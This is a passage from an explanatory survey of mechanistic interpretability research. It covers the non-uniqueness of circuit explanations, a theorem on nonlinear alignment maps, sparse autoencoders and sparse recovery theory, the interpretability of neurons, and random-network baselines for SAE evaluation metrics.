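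Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. XOR could be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and these have different intermediate steps. To test for an algorithm, researchers use interchange interventions:

1. Run the algorithm on one input, but give one of its intermediate variables the value it would have on a second input.
2. Do the same in the network, by patching the activations that supposedly store that variable.
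3. Check whether the two outputs agree.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which an algorithm and a network agree after matching interventions. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for XOR. Both reached 100%, and together they fitted the network perfectly in 159 different ways.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When each hidden layer grew from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one interpretation in the circuit-first search, and fewer than 2% did in the algorithm-first search.

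Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in a different part of the network as a rival explanation, so 45,543 explanations does not mean 45,543 different algorithms. The circuit-first search also tests candidates only on ordinary inputs, and in the OR-gate network, forcing values ruled out some circuits that fit those inputs. The 159 matches are more troubling because they held up under interventions.

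XOR may also make it unusually easy to find many explanations, since it leaves much of the network unused. Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decline stopped being statistically significant after four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few small layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Adding the intact earlier layers to any of these gives a valid circuit for the whole network, so the ambiguity doesn't depend on the task being a logic gate.

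### A theorem about unrestricted maps

In larger networks, a variable is usually spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search, a method from Atticus Geiger and co-authors, handles this by learning an alignment map, a reversible rule for describing a layer's activations in new coordinates. The researcher swaps one or more of these coordinates between two runs, then converts back to the original ones. Researchers usually allow only rotations and similar linear maps because they assume that networks represent concepts as directions, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear.

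Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. It is possible to list the inputs, even if the list is infinite, as it is for text.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
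3. At every layer, there is some activation that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for language models, though they acknowledge that the second and third can fail. They show that the second holds almost surely for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding.

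The XOR network illustrates why the theorem is true. Suppose the algorithm is "A or B, but not both", and V is the variable that records whether both inputs are 1. The researcher runs the network on (0, 1) and patches in V from a run on (1, 1). The algorithm predicts an output of 0, because V is 1. Since each input has its own activation, a flexible enough map can translate the activation for (0, 1) into "V = 0, and the input was (0, 1)". Patching changes this to "V = 1, and the input was (0, 1)". No real input produces that combination, so the map can translate it into any unused activation, including one for which the network outputs 0. The intervention succeeds however the network normally computes XOR, because the map itself selects an activation that gives the predicted output.

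Sutter and colleagues trained maps to test whether those that exist in theory can be found in practice. One task was to say whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that both pairs contain identical objects or both contain different ones. With flexible maps, an algorithm for this task reached over 80% interchange accuracy even in networks with random weights. Another algorithm, which only stores the first object, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. The researchers suspect that their flexible map was too small to find the match.

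The experiments also used the indirect object task from the GPT-2 case, on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. With flexible maps, it fitted randomly initialized models of every size perfectly. It also fitted, though less well, the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which doesn't cover networks that fail the task.

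In the largest model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and approached 100% only at the end of training. A researcher who used the random network as a null model would therefore reject the flexible maps and have some reason to trust the linear ones.

### Limiting the maps

An obvious response is to decide in advance which maps to allow. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) does this by defining implementation relative to a class of maps. On the task with pairs of objects, earlier researchers had found no match between the algorithm's variables and sets of individual neurons, but a rotation was enough to reveal one. The paper also reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do.

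Sutter and colleagues agree that linear maps are sensible if there is reason to think the features are linear. Otherwise, they see no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and they note that NLP researchers never settled the same argument about probes. A match found with linear maps therefore depends on an assumption about the network. This is one reason for later proposals that papers disclose their identification assumptions.

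Even rotations can mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but connects to nothing downstream. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this neuron reads −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman". The model writes "is" when the value along a separate direction is below zero and "are" when it is above, and that value is −1 for both subjects. The activations are then (−3, −1) and (3, −1). A 45-degree rotation creates an axis halfway between the original two. Patching the woman's value on this axis into the man's run adds 3 to both numbers and gives (0, 2), so the model writes "The man next to the counter are".

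It looks as if the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs, which no competent model of English does. Ablating the gender neuron would expose the mistake, since the model's answers would not change. In real models, the misleading direction is rarely so completely disconnected from the output. The researchers found features of this kind in pretrained models on verb agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that a match between a network and an algorithm under interventions does not generally show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is.

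### Testing on new cases, or accepting several explanations

Researchers can also require a map to work on data outside its training set. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as an extreme form of overfitting. When they trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. But the same kind of map did well on new sentences with familiar names, so a random split of the data would have missed the problem. The new cases have to differ in a way that matters to the claim, as the 400-bracket strings did for Wen and colleagues. A parasite feature might pass even this test, because its two directions could both work on new sentences.

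Others question whether an explanation has to be unique. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise treats explanations as models that researchers should judge by how well they support prediction and control. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) assumes that circuits and alignment maps are not unique, and looks for ways to compare interpretations anyway.

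Several explanations can also be true together if they describe a network at different levels, such as "it computes XOR" and "it combines an OR gate with an AND gate." That does not remove the ambiguity in the logic-gate study, because Méloux and colleagues fixed the level and counted only conflicting explanations of the algorithm or its location.

The choice among these explanations doesn't matter if the only goal is to predict the XOR network's output, because all four possible inputs are known. But a language model will always receive text that nobody has tested, and explanations that agree on every test so far may predict different outputs for that text.

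## Case: sparse autoencoders and the theory of sparse recovery

Researchers could list every competing explanation of the logic-gate networks because the networks were small, but nobody can do that for the features of a language model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns one dictionary for the model's activations, and a different dictionary might describe them equally well. Signal-processing researchers had already proved theorems about when a sparse description is unique.

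### The model and the training loss

SAEs rest on the assumption that each activation x, a list of n numbers, is a sum of a few feature directions:

x = a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + … + a_m f_m.

Here m is much larger than n, and nearly all of the coefficients a_j are zero. Researchers can record x, but they see neither the directions nor the coefficients. The SAE makes its own guess at both. Its encoder computes coefficients z from x in a single step, by multiplying x by a matrix, adding a constant to each entry and setting negative results to zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as

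x̂ = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_m d_m + b,

where the d_j are the dictionary items, each of length 1, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimize the average over many activations of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z_1 + z_2 + … + z_m).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ determines how much it counts.

In the earlier example with P = (1, 0), Q = (0, 1) and R = (0.6, 0.8), the reading (3, 4) can be explained exactly as either 5R or 3P + 4Q. The coefficients add up to 5 in the first case and 7 in the second, so the penalty favors R regardless of what produced the reading. The penalty also makes coefficients too small. If the true coefficient of an isolated item is 5, the loss (5 − z)² + λz is lowest at z = 5 − λ/2. Some newer designs, such as the TopK SAE, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest coefficients.

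The loss has no term for the true directions f_j, and sometimes it is lower for a wrong dictionary. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" by two directions at right angles, and both have a coefficient of 1 in texts about dogs. With the true dictionary, the penalty on these texts is 2λ. A dictionary with an item halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the same activation with a single coefficient of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41λ. Its separate "animal" item would then respond to cats and horses but not to dogs. David Chanin and co-authors found gaps of this kind in real SAEs and called the problem feature absorption.

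In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. Their dictionaries had 73,728 items, 32 times the number of dimensions, with between 80 and 320 items active at once, depending on the setting.

### When a sparse representation is unique

In 1996, Olshausen and Field fitted essentially the same model to small patches of nature photographs. The learned dictionary items looked like short edges at particular positions and angles, much like the patterns that excite cells in the primary visual cortex, even though the algorithm was not designed to look for edges. This was striking evidence that sparse coding had found something real, but it rested on a resemblance, not on a proof that no other dictionary would fit the patches equally well.

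Compressed sensing, a field that grew up in the 2000s, studies when a few measurements are enough to recover a sparse signal. One of its basic problems assumes that the researcher already knows the dictionary and only has to find out which items are active. David Donoho and Michael Elad gave a guarantee for this in 2003. It depends on the coherence μ, the largest overlap between any two dictionary items. (The overlap is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 for a right angle and 1 for the same line.) If x has a representation with k active items and

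k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2,

then every other representation of x needs more items.

The proof takes only a few steps:

1. Suppose two different representations of x each use at most k items. Subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most 2k items that adds up to zero.
2. Take the item with the largest coefficient in this combination, and call the size of that coefficient c. The other items have to cancel it.
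3. There are at most 2k − 1 others. Each has a coefficient no larger than c and an overlap of at most μ with the first item, so together they can cancel at most (2k − 1)μc.
4. Therefore (2k − 1)μ must be at least 1, which means that k is at least (1 + 1/μ)/2.

In the example with P, Q and R, the largest overlap is 0.8, between Q and R. The bound is (1 + 1.25)/2 = 1.125, so the guarantee covers only one active item.

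For a dictionary the size of those on Gemma-2-2B, the coherence can't be arbitrarily small, because 73,728 directions have to share 2,304 dimensions. The Welch bound, from a 1974 paper by the engineer Lloyd Welch, gives the minimum:

μ ≥ √[(m − n) / (n(m − 1))] = √[71,424 / (2,304 × 73,727)] ≈ 0.0205.

Substituting 0.0205 into the uniqueness condition gives (1 + 48.8)/2 ≈ 24.9. Even with the best possible dictionary, the guarantee covers at most 24 active items, but researchers often use 80 or more. Among 73,728 directions chosen at random, the closest pair would have an overlap of about 0.13, and the guarantee would cover only four active items.

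A representation with 80 items may still be unambiguous, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible set of active items and every choice of coefficients. If just two of the 73,728 items in the dictionary overlap by 0.9, the guarantee drops to one active item, even for activations that involve neither of them.

Average-case theory instead deals with typical signals. Donoho and Jared Tanner studied random dictionaries in which any set of items is equally likely to be active. They analyzed the standard recovery method, which chooses the exact representation with the smallest total of absolute coefficients. In large dimensions, this method nearly always finds the right answer if the number of active items is below a sharp threshold, and nearly always fails above it. For 2,304 dimensions and 73,728 items, their formula gives a threshold of a little over 300 active items, or nearly 380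 if the coefficients can't be negative, as in an SAE. Joel Tropp and others obtained more modest results for fixed dictionaries of low coherence, where only the active set is random.

On this account, 80 active items do not prevent recovery, but the features of a language model are not active at random. "Paris" and "France" appear together far more often than by chance, and their directions may overlap for the same reason. In addition, the threshold applies to exact measurements, whereas SAEs reconstruct activations only approximately.

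An SAE also doesn't use the standard recovery method. Charles O'Neill and co-authors used compressed sensing to prove that its one-step encoder is too simple for accurate recovery, even in cases that other methods can solve. The example of P, Q and R shows why. Suppose only one of them is active at a time, but at any strength, so that the answer is unique. The SAE needs a unit that responds to R but never to P or Q, however strong they are. The unit must give the first coordinate a weight of zero or less so that it never responds to P, and the second coordinate a weight of zero or less so that it never responds to Q. It then can't respond to R, because both of R's coordinates are positive. A method that compares the three candidates one by one can still identify the active one.

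### Learning the dictionary too

SAE researchers don't know the dictionary in advance, which makes the problem harder. Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer proved in 2015 that the data can still determine it. Their main condition is that no two different combinations of k items from the true dictionary give the same result. If any algorithm then finds a dictionary of the same size that represents every sample exactly with k items, and there are enough suitably varied samples, that dictionary must be the true one, apart from the order and scaling of the items.

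The result is hard to apply to SAEs because it requires enough samples and an exact fit. The number of samples in their proof grows with the number of possible sets of k items, and there are about 10^270 ways to choose 80 items out of 73,728. Korznikov and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens. Far fewer samples than the proof uses may suffice in practice, and Charles Garfinkle and Hillar later showed that far fewer sets can be enough. They also allowed for noise and for dictionaries that are too large, but the theorems still require a very close fit. With a looser fit, a wrong dictionary can do well, as Korznikov and colleagues found when they tested SAEs on artificial data with known features.

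### The practitioners' evidence

*Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, made a different kind of case for SAEs. The team learned a dictionary of more than 4,000 items from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, the items included ones for DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements. A rater scored neurons and dictionary items for interpretability without knowing which was which. On a scale up to 14, the median was 12 for dictionary items and 0 for neurons.

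Bricken and colleagues also studied a few features closely, much as *Zoom In* had studied curve detectors. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. Raising its activation made the model write Arabic. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of languages, so the SAE had isolated something that no single neuron did. When they trained an SAE on a second transformer with a different random initialization, they found counterparts to many of the features.

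A major concern was whether the method would work on a large model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million items. On average, fewer than 300 items were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. One item responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images. When the researchers fixed that item's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

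These experiments are good evidence that particular features exist. Claude 3 Sonnet has a direction that responds to mentions of the bridge and makes the model talk about it, and this would remain true if another dictionary described the rest of the activations differently. The 2024 results already gave reasons to doubt the much stronger claim that an SAE lists the features of a model. About 65% of the items in the largest dictionary were never active in a large sample of text. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found items for only about 60% of them.

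### Different seeds, different features

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI tested uniqueness in 2025. They trained SAEs on the same model with the same data, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights, and paired the items of the resulting dictionaries as closely as possible. For SAEs with about 131,000 items, trained on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the items were shared across seeds. Dictionaries varied with the seed in three language models and with several SAE designs. SAEs trained with the penalty above were more stable than TopK SAEs.

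Paulo and Belrose conclude that researchers should treat an SAE's dictionary as a useful way of dividing up activation space, not as a complete list of what the model uses. The remaining 70% could still be meaningful. If a model has a million features and each SAE has room for 131,000 of them, two SAEs could find mostly different features that are all real. Two SAEs could also divide the same region differently, for instance if one separates dogs by breed and the other by activity. But in either case, a study's finding that a feature is important or absent may depend on the seed.

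In a position paper later that year, Xiangchen Song, Aashiq Muhamed and co-authors, including Kun Zhang, who is known for work on causal discovery, argued that the field should prioritize consistency between runs. They proposed matching the items of two dictionaries one to one and reporting the average overlap of the matched pairs. TopK SAEs on language model activations reached 0.80 with well-chosen settings, so the instability isn't inevitable. However, the average would also be 0.80 if half the pairs matched perfectly and the other half overlapped by 0.6, which would leave half the items without a close counterpart.

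Consistency is easier to check than truth because it doesn't require knowing the real features. But an SAE that always starts from the same random directions and never changes them would be perfectly consistent without learning anything. Consistency therefore rules out only one kind of error, though inconsistency is strong evidence that the training procedure doesn't identify a single dictionary.

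### Theorems about SAEs themselves

Older theorems concern dictionaries in general or a particular recovery method. From 2025 theorists began to prove results about SAEs as people train them.

Jingyi Cui and co-authors gave three conditions under which an SAE recovers the true features: the features are extremely sparse, the SAE's own activations are sparse, and the SAE has enough items. "Extremely sparse" here means that the probability of any given feature being active approaches zero, so features hardly ever overlap. In an SAE on Gemma-2-2B with 80 of 73,728 items active per token, the average item is active on only about 0.1% of tokens, but it still appears alongside about 79 others. A revised version of the paper more pessimistically concludes that SAEs generally fail to recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse, and it proposes changing the weights in the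 loss to reduce the problem.

Siyu Chen and co-authors, including statisticians at Yale, designed an SAE training method so that they could prove it recovers features. It adjusts each unit's bias term during training so that the unit is active about as often as it should be. They proved that the method recovers every feature if the data come from their statistical model, in which activations are sparse mixtures of underlying features. A practical version did better than standard SAEs on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The proof can't show that those models' activations fit the statistical model, so the practical results have to be judged without relying on it.

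Yiming Tang and co-authors explain some of the failures in work first released in December 2025. They show that SAEs and several related methods share one kind of optimization problem, which can have many equally good solutions as well as poor ones where training gets stuck. This leads to both absorbed features and dictionary items that never activate. Their remedy is to tie part of the dictionary to known directions, which requires first finding a few true features by other means.

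All three papers make assumptions about features that nobody can observe directly. Researchers can count how many dictionary elements an SAE uses, but that number partly reflects the sparsity setting they chose. Theorists and practitioners are furthest apart here, because a proof about the wrong data model doesn't help someone studying Claude, and a theorist can't work out which data model is right from a convincing example of a feature.

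### Are neurons good enough?

A network's neurons are part of the network itself, so they don't depend on a training seed chosen by the researcher. Each neuron adds a fixed direction, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. If neurons were interpretable, researchers wouldn't need to recover a dictionary, at least for the MLPs. In late 2026 several practitioners claimed that neurons are mostly interpretable.

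The best-known claim is in Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), which argues that the evidence for polysemantic neurons, those that respond to unrelated things, was misread. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped persuade the field that such neurons are common as a co-author of *Zoom In*. A famous neuron in InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes this to a V shape that both contain, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Almost no neurons in the network's last layer had seemed interpretable, but 99–100% did after Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements to its design. The model's size and training data stayed the same, which counts against the idea that the network had mixed up its features for lack of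 room.

For language models, Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The audits treat each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures could be explained by how the neuron developed during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata admits that the percentages depend on how weak an activation has to be before it no longer counts, and on what counts as one job. These choices leave a lot of room for generous interpretation, especially when the same person proposes a connection and decides whether it is reasonable.

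The companion paper gives firmer tests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialized groups of neurons called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons and then tested the descriptions in several ways:

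- A judge model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.
- Activations simulated from the description made up for 73% of the restorable damage from ablating a neuron, in the range where it fires strongly.
- The agents wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Writing new text is the most demanding test, because a description that only summarized known examples would probably fail it. The 95% is less impressive for neurons that rarely fire. If a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires, then in 1,000 passages the judge will usually catch the one where it fires but wrongly flag about 50 others. Only about 2% of the passages it flags will be correct.

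In November, Anthropic published related work by Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output. Most earlier research had looked at what makes a neuron fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for the writer of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. Someone reading the inputs would call this neuron polysemantic, but its effect is the same both times. In about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, because a neuron that did two unrelated jobs on different occasions would count against Cammarata but would not necessarily add to the 1%.

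In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that selected neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

A layer in superposition stores more features than it has neurons, so some of its neurons must respond to several features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can also respond to several features without superposition. For example, two features in a layer of two neurons could lie along directions halfway between the neurons. Both neurons would then respond to both features, although the layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Evidence that neurons are rarely polysemantic therefore counts against superposition within the MLPs, but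 doesn't rule it out in the residual stream. Gemma-2-2B has 9,216 neurons in each of its 26 layers, and together they write about 240,000 directions into a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects overlapping directions in the residual stream but not among the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If that is right, anyone who wants to read the residual stream still faces the recovery problem.

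Some critics objected to the scale of the conclusions. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* quotes several of them from a report in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

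In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the sparsity experiment on 23 open models to find how many neurons each must keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. For Goodfire's own model, Tigges and colleagues had left alone one expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. These results don't show that individual neurons are hard to describe, but a person can't read an explanation that involves 286,000 of them for a single token.

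testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked which texts Goodfire had used, and suggested repeating the tests on gibberish, jailbreak prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. A description should also tell researchers more about the model's behavior than they could learn by reading the prompt. The 90% figure has yet to face an independent check. inneratom-ai has announced a labeling study to provide one.

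## Case: sparse autoencoders compared with random baselines

Researchers can't check an SAE's dictionary against a language model's true features, so they rely on scores for how well the SAE reconstructs activations, how accurately another model can describe the dictionary's items, or how well a single item predicts a concept. A high score means little unless researchers know what the same procedure would score when there is nothing to discover. Two groups tested this in 2025 and 2026, one by randomizing the language model and the other by randomizing parts of the SAE.

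### Saliency maps and a dead fish

Both borrowed their logic from work on image classifiers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and co-authors reasoned that everything a network has learned is in its weights, so an explanation that helps with debugging must change when the weights change. Their smallest example is the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which a gradient method explains with the pair (w₁, w₂). If the weights are 3 and 1, the first input matters three times as much as the second. Random weights of −0.5 and 2 give a completely different explanation.

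They randomized the weights of real networks all at once, then in a cascade through the layers, then one layer at a time, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In a second test, they retrained the network on images with shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods that failed. The maps from these methods did not depend on the model's weights or training data, however convincing they looked.

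Whether a saliency method passed the comparison with a random network depended on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a test on pictures that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the label and differed from a random network's maps. Guided backpropagation, which had failed earlier, passed this test. A comparison with a random network is therefore most informative on a task where the trained network's explanation should differ from the random network's.

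The dead salmon was a cleaner null model than a random network. Any response it showed to human emotions had to be a mistake, which a correction for multiple comparisons could fix. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a simple probe on a BERT model with random weights, tested on 300 sentences from film reviews, predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance. Correcting for multiple comparisons would not remove that result, because the activations do carry information about the words.

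### Transformers with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), at the University of Bristol, tested whether the usual SAE scores distinguish a trained transformer from a random one. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on five versions of each Pythia model they used, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The versions differ in their token embeddings (the lists of numbers that initially represent the tokens) and in their other weights.

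| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Fully re-randomized | Random | Random |
| Re-randomized except embeddings | Trained | Random |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Noise control | Fresh noise every time a token appears | Trained |

For the two re-randomized versions, Heap and colleagues gave each random weight matrix the same mean and variance as the trained one. The third version kept both the trained embeddings and the trained weights that convert the final activations into logits. In the noise control, the word "span" gets a different list of numbers each time it occurs, so no item can learn to detect it.

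They scored 100 randomly chosen items from each SAE with an automated procedure:

1. Collect passages in which the item is active.
2. Ask a language model (here a 70-billion-parameter Llama) to describe what the item responds to.
3. Mark some tokens in other passages, either tokens that activate the item or tokens that don't.
4. Ask the language model to judge from the description whether each passage has the right tokens marked.

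The score is the probability that a correctly marked example gets a higher rating than an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across model sizes, the random transformers scored much closer to the trained ones than to the noise control. Standard measures of reconstruction showed the same pattern. The comparison could not use another common measure, how much a model's predictions worsen when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations, because a random transformer predicts badly either way.

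Heap and colleagues suspected that the items themselves were different, so they measured how widely each item's activity is spread over the vocabulary. If p_t is the share of an item's total activation that falls on token t, its entropy is

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t.

An item that responds only to "span" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained transformers, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random ones it stayed low because most items responded to one or a few tokens. Entropy therefore separated the trained networks from the random ones, which the automated scores had not done. It isn't a measure of interpretability by itself, however, because it was also high in the noise control.

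An average score can hide such a difference. Suppose that 90% of a random network's items respond to a single token and score 0.95, while the other 10% make no sense and score 0.55. In a trained network, suppose that only 40% of items respond to a single token and score 0.95, while the other 60% respond to something more abstract and score 0.88. Both averages round to 0.91.

The paper was first called *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* but appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The new title attributes the problem to the scores instead of the SAEs, and the experiments support that change.

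### What practitioners replied

Practitioners discussed the first version in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One of them pointed out that single-token items are the easiest to describe, and that all three items the paper sampled from a random network were single-token. The thread also quotes an earlier experiment from *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on their one-layer transformer with random weights. They found many single-token items but could not make sense of most of the others. Automated scores also favored the trained transformer, at least once single-token items were set aside. Practitioners therefore already knew of the comparison with a random network by 2025, and Heap and colleagues extended it to many layers and much larger models.

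This reply assumes that a random network preserves structure already present in the text. There is a short argument for that. Suppose an embedding is a sparse combination of dictionary items, x = Dz. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The dictionary has changed from D to WD, but the coefficients z have not, so the same few items are active. An SAE could find them in the random network's activations just as it could in the embeddings. Heap and colleagues make this argument, and the noise control supports it, since the scores depend on tokens having consistent embeddings. However, they found that a small random MLP produced fairly sparse outputs even when its input was plain noise. Some of the sparsity that SAEs rely on may therefore come from the network's design rather than the text.

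The reply is correct, but it limits what an SAE's findings can show. If an SAE finds an item for "span" in a random network, the item is real and its description is accurate, but it describes the text. Finding the same item in a trained model is therefore not evidence of what the model learned.

A second reply was that a weak metric doesn't make the features false. One post quoted in the thread, apparently by Leo Gao, who had trained very large SAEs at OpenAI, blamed the way researchers evaluate SAEs and offered to bet strongly that features from random networks would be much worse on closer inspection. The logic is sound. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that an SAE's features reflect learned computation, and a high score is 90% likely whether they do or not. Seeing a high score should leave the researcher's estimate at 50%, because the score isn't evidence either way. Other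 kinds of evidence still count, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature that made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the bridge. Heap and colleagues agree, and write that they do not claim SAEs miss everything that training adds.

Results on other measures have mostly supported Gao's bet. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, compared SAEs on a trained and a randomized one-billion-parameter Pythia model. The trained model's SAEs were much better at isolating known concepts and at removing misleading correlations from a classifier. They were only slightly better on automated interpretability, and worse on one test of whether removing features affects only the intended concept. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that SAEs on a random GPT-2 could also get high automated scores, but their features did not reappear when the SAE was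 trained from a different seed. Seed instability is also a problem for SAEs on trained models, as the previous case showed, but it was worse for the random model.

A practitioner who cited a high average score as evidence of learned features still has to withdraw that argument, even though there may be other reasons to think the features are real.

### Artificial data with known features

Korznikov and colleagues tested recovery directly, using artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and made each activation by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. Each SAE had 3,200 dictionary items and a target of 20 active ones, to match the data. They counted a feature as recovered if some dictionary item overlapped with it by more than 0.8.

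In one version of the data, some features were active far more often than others, as researchers find in practice. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. That level of reconstruction would not look alarming in a real model, where nobody can count the missing features; Anthropic's SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance. When every feature was equally common, two of the designs still explained 67% of the variance but recovered 3 of the 3,200 features.

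The exception was the TopK SAE, which keeps exactly the 20 largest coefficients for every activation. It recovered 43% of the features in the first version and 99.9% in the second. BatchTopK, one of the designs that failed, seems only slightly different. It chooses the largest coefficients across a whole batch of activations, so some activations keep more coefficients than others.

These data have 32 features per dimension, like the SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, but they are harder because 20 features are active per 100 dimensions, compared with 3.5–14 for Gemma. By Donoho and Tanner's formula from the previous case, the standard recovery method works only up to about 16 active features per 100 dimensions, even with the true dictionary, so we should hardly expect an SAE to identify every active feature. But TopK's 99.9% shows that the data contained enough information to find the directions, so the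 difficulty of the task doesn't justify the other designs' worse results.

The features in this experiment were also independent of one another, unlike "Paris" and "France". Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on an outside benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again did best. Its average overlap with the true features was 0.83 at its better setting, while no other design exceeded 0.50. This advantage did not carry over to the experiments on Gemma, so TopK may not be the right choice for language models.

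### Freezing parts of the SAE

For those experiments, Korznikov and colleagues left the language model alone and crippled the SAE. They made three baselines:

- In the Frozen Decoder, the dictionary directions are random and never change. The encoder learns when to use them.
- In the Frozen Encoder, the weights that determine which activations trigger each item are random and never change. The thresholds and the dictionary directions can still adapt.
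- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, each dictionary direction starts at random and can move, but must keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

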